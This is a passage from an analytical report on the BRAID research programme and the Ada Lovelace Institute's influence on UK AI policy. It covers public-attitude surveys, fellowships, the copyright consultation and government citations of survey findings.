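The survey and the workshops seem to give different results on the environment. Only 26% of survey respondents chose environmental harm as a concern about LLMs, but O'Keeffe describes serious environmental damage as a "red line" for the workshop participants. One explanation is that people care once they learn how much energy and water AI uses. Another is that the course steered them. The organisation We and AI helped to develop and deliver the course, whose core lessons were that AI isn't artificial, isn't like a human, isn't always right and isn't neutral. Each lesson can be defended, but together they lean towards caution, and the published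 programme lists no session in which an enthusiast made the opposite case. The participants were also unusually active in their communities. Without a comparison group that took a different course, there is no way to separate these explanations.

The study cannot show how common any view is, and the researchers do not claim that it can. They had trouble recruiting men from poorer backgrounds, and some participants' views appear in the evidence much more than others'. But the study reached people whom a national survey would struggle to find. One Belfast participant, an asylum seeker, was frightened by the idea of the Home Office using AI in decisions on applications. The national survey covered eight uses of AI, none of which involved immigration.

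## How the work reached UK policymakers

In August 2026, Pirie (2026) wrote in *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September* that BRAID's researchers and partners "continue to influence policy", but gave no examples. Such influence is easy to overstate, because a report addressed to policymakers may not affect their decisions, and policymakers may cite research to support decisions they had already made. The best-documented policy change to come out of BRAID was at Arts Council England, through a fellowship in which the Institute was not the partner. Government bodies have cited the Institute's survey, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it.

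### Scoping projects and fellowships

The Institute was meant to help shape BRAID's funding calls, but UKRI did not specify in its 2023 call for scoping projects what the Institute contributed. Each project could cost up to £312,500, of which AHRC would pay 80%, and needed leaders from at least three disciplines. Applicants had to explore at least three of five topics, such as the barriers to responsible AI in their chosen setting, or the people and interests with power over it. Outside partners were optional. AHRC mainly wanted the ten projects to prepare for the later demonstrator projects, so any effect on government policy would be indirect.

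The first fellowships were a more direct route because every fellow had an outside partner. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *AI, Arts and humanities research, and BRAID Fellowships*, the Institute, the BBC, Microsoft and Ikea were among the organisations that set challenges for applicants. Applicants could choose one of these challenges or bring their own topic and partner.

BRAID awarded £2.4 million to 17 fellows in 2024. None of their partners was a government department. Scotland's Futures Forum, the Scottish Parliament's think tank, and the NHS Digital Academy had set challenges, but neither is on the University of Edinburgh's list of fellows and their partners.

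One fellow, Federica Lucivero of the University of Oxford's Ethox Centre, worked with the Institute and set out to develop tools to help policymakers use "moral imagination", which here means thinking creatively about how a new technology might change what people do and value. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had already worked with the Institute on genomics, was also a partner. According to the Ethox Centre, the team planned to interview people involved in AI policy and government foresight, design the tools with arts and humanities researchers and practitioners, and then test and revise them with three groups in government.

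Fellowships in that round lasted up to 18 months, so the project has probably finished. But the Ethox Centre's description is still written as a plan. It does not name the three groups or report any results, so it is unknown whether any official has used the tools.

### A fellowship without the Institute

Oonagh Murphy of Goldsmiths, University of London, held a fellowship in the same round with Arts Council England, which distributes public money to the arts. UKRI's *Building a responsible AI framework for the cultural sector* reports that, with Murphy's guidance, the Arts Council introduced an AI policy covering its 700 staff. It also stated publicly that AI will not influence decisions on the £600 million it awards in grants each year. Applicants may use generative AI to help draft an application, but the idea must be their own. The Arts Council has since created a permanent full-time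 job, "Responsible AI Tech Champion", to help cultural organisations with the technology.

Murphy also produced a report and a toolkit that other organisations can adapt. UKRI lists six organisations that are "beginning to engage with and apply this approach", including the National Gallery, the British Council and Creative Scotland. That wording could cover anything from reading the toolkit to adopting a policy.

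This is the funder's own account, and the Arts Council might have written an AI policy anyway, as many large employers have. But a staff policy, a public commitment on grants and a new job are specific decisions that an outsider could check. They are also a public body's decisions about its own conduct, which is much easier to change than the law.

The choice of partner probably explains much of the difference between the two fellowships. The Arts Council could adopt Murphy's recommendations itself, whereas the Institute can only recommend Lucivero's tools, so the project also needed officials to try the tools and decide to keep them. If they do, the tools could affect decisions in several parts of government, which a project with a single host is less likely to do.

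### The copyright consultation

The BRAID researchers' response to the government's copyright consultation can't count as evidence of the Institute's influence, whatever effect it had. The response and the journalism workshop's report both date from February 2025 and deal with AI companies' use of other people's work, but Bryan-Kinns and colleagues do not cite the workshop anywhere in their 23 pages. They had little time to use its report, which came out in the month the consultation closed. None of the nine researchers wrote that report or had the Institute as a fellowship partner, and they mention the Institute only in a standard description of BRAID at the end.

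The response does discuss some of the same issues. Bahareh Heravi, who held a fellowship with the BBC, objected that a developer might disclose only that its training data included news from Facebook or a Google news service. A newspaper could not tell from this whether the developer had used its articles.

The nine researchers were less united than the response's title suggests, so officials received a set of expert arguments, some of them in tension, rather than a common position from BRAID. Six of the nine rejected the government's preferred option, the training exception with an opt-out. The other three took no position on it, though one of them, Mercedes Bunz, argued elsewhere in the response that a legal right to opt out would strengthen the position of artists and other producers. Anna-Maria Sichani warned that museums and libraries might close their open collections to keep AI companies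 out. Paula Westenberger shared this concern but also quoted the opposite view, that a publicly funded institution should want AI to learn from trustworthy material.

The UK government announced its conclusions on 18 March 2026 in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares them with what the researchers had asked for.

| Issue | BRAID researchers, February 2025 | Government, March 2026 |
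|---|---|---|
| Training exception with an opt-out | Six opposed it | No longer the preferred option; no replacement chosen |
| Disclosure of training sources | Six wanted it, several of them as a legal duty | Will develop best practice with industry, which may inform later legislation |
| Licensing | Collett wanted rules on fair payment; Bryan-Kinns wanted state support for collective licensing | Will not intervene at this stage |
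| Copyright in works with no human author | Bryan-Kinns and Heravi opposed keeping it | Proposes to remove it |

The government moved towards the researchers' position on the opt-out and on works without a human author, but most respondents to those questions had wanted the same. The researchers' response was one of 11,520. Many of the others came from creators and followed template letters. Some people in the AI and research sectors also opposed the opt-out, but because they thought it would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries. The government said it changed its mind because of the strength of these views, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry. Officials read every response, so the researchers' arguments may have helped, but the government would very probably have dropped its proposal even without them.

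The government has decided little since then. It promised a review of how creators can control the use of their work. In August 2026 it told the supporters of Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, that the review would look at best practice on disclosing training data, though the petition had asked for a legal duty. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for the creative industries that the government had still not set out what regulation it intended. In this letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage also asked which minister was now in charge of the subject and when the government would begin a consultation, due that summer, on digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

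### Who has used the survey

The survey of public attitudes is easier to trace in government documents. The Home Office cites it in the UK Government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* as evidence that the public supports the technology. The passage includes the Institute's finding that 91% of people saw police facial recognition as beneficial, but omits its findings that 39% were concerned about it and that concern was higher among Black and Asian respondents.

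The citation also played little part in the policy itself. The Home Office published its report with its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, in which the minister's evidence of public support is a national survey that the department had run itself. The minister accepted that using facial recognition on a much larger scale requires a more specific legal framework, and mentioned listening to civil society groups, academics and regulators. The Institute claims influence over the governance of biometrics and may have been one of those groups. If so, its effect came more from years of argument about biometrics than from the cited survey.

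The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, used the Ada–Turing survey in setting out its priorities. Its *Artificial intelligence and biometrics strategy* cites both the first and second surveys in its footnotes, but BRAID supported only the second. According to SCL's *ICO issues AI and biometrics strategy* (2025), the regulator quoted the finding that 64% of people expect employers to rely too heavily on AI in recruitment. That figure can't come from the second survey, which did not ask about recruitment. It more likely comes from the first, which covered more than twice as many uses of AI. At least some of the survey's influence on the ICO therefore probably predates BRAID's support.

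Policy institutes have used the survey to support different arguments. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) cited it alongside their own poll of 3,727 adults in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI. From the survey, they concluded that people are more positive about specific uses with clear benefits, such as assessing cancer risk, and more comfortable when there are safeguards. They recommended filling gaps in the law and strengthening existing regulators, but considered the UK's sector-by-sector approach to regulating AI sound. They aimed to build enough justified trust for adoption to speed up.

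The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a stronger conclusion from public opinion. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), a member of its staff, argued that the public wants stricter, binding controls while the UK government and the EU are moving towards lighter ones. Parker wanted AI to be "safe before sale". The survey is compatible with both positions because respondents were not asked to choose between kinds of law or to weigh regulation against speed.

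Parliament has heard the Institute's views, but the survey's part in this is uncertain. Michael Birtwistle, who leads the Institute's law and policy work, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), lists his employer as the "Ada Lovelace Foundation". In September 2026 the committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

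This is close to what the Institute wants, and a stronger result than a citation. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, and the summary and introduction of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), do not mention the survey. The committee can only make recommendations to the government, and it was still asking for a bill eighteen months after the Institute published the survey.

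### The landscape study

BRAID's academic work also drew on the Institute's evidence. In June 2025 BRAID published *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, its history of the field by the philosophers Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor. They argue that companies and governments have retreated from their earlier commitments. Their examples include Google dropping its promise not to develop AI weapons, and the UK and US declining to sign the statement from the 2025 AI summit in Paris. They argue that this retreat is unwise, citing the second Ada–Turing survey as evidence that public concern is rising and that people are "highly exposed" to harms from AI-generated content.

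The survey supports the claim about rising concern better than the claim about exposure, which rests on people's guesses.

Tollon and Vallor draw seven lessons from the field's early years:

- "AI" is a moving target, so its meaning in "responsible AI" keeps changing.
- The field must include the communities that AI affects.
- Narrowly technical approaches do not work.
- Responsible AI can't last without public trust.
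- Good intentions are not enough.
- The field has to ask wider questions than whether a system is ethical or legal.
- Responsible AI needs continuing care, like an ecosystem, and is not a problem that anyone can solve once.

The survey is most relevant to the lesson about trust. AHRC had expected the academics to supply scholarship and the Institute connections, but here the Institute supplied evidence for a scholarly argument. The study is written partly for people in government, and it opens with the claim that their plans for growth through AI will fail unless the technology is safe, fair and accountable. There is no evidence so far that the study changed what policymakers did.

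### Do academics need a translator?

Serena Oduro, Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer (2025) studied two attempts to connect researchers with government: a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. In *Troubling translation*, they conclude that researchers need relationships with policymakers as well as simpler communication, and have to deal with differences in power and working conditions between the two groups. This challenges the common explanation that research has so little effect because academics write for each other and need an intermediary to put their findings simply.

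Both cases are American, and UK institutions differ, so the conclusion may not fully apply in the UK. Three of the four researchers also work at Data & Society, a research institute that does much the same work as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and such organisations have a stake in the idea that relationships matter.

BRAID's experience mostly fits their argument. Murphy worked with the organisation that would make the decision, and it changed its policy. The copyright researchers answered the government's questions one by one, in fairly plain language, but their effect is impossible to detect. The survey is a partial exception, since a percentage is about the simplest kind of research finding, and officials used it. But its simplicity also made it easy for the Home Office to use the 91% without the accompanying concerns.

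An intermediary can still be useful, and the Institute has the kind of relationships with policymakers that Meyer and colleagues consider important. Their argument counts against using an intermediary mainly to rewrite academic papers. They also recommend that researchers make more use of the ways governments already involve them in policymaking, which many academics may not know about.

BRAID has since tried something similar without the Institute. In 2025, BRAID and the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, appointed seven fellows to support policy and regulatory work in government departments and agencies, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*.
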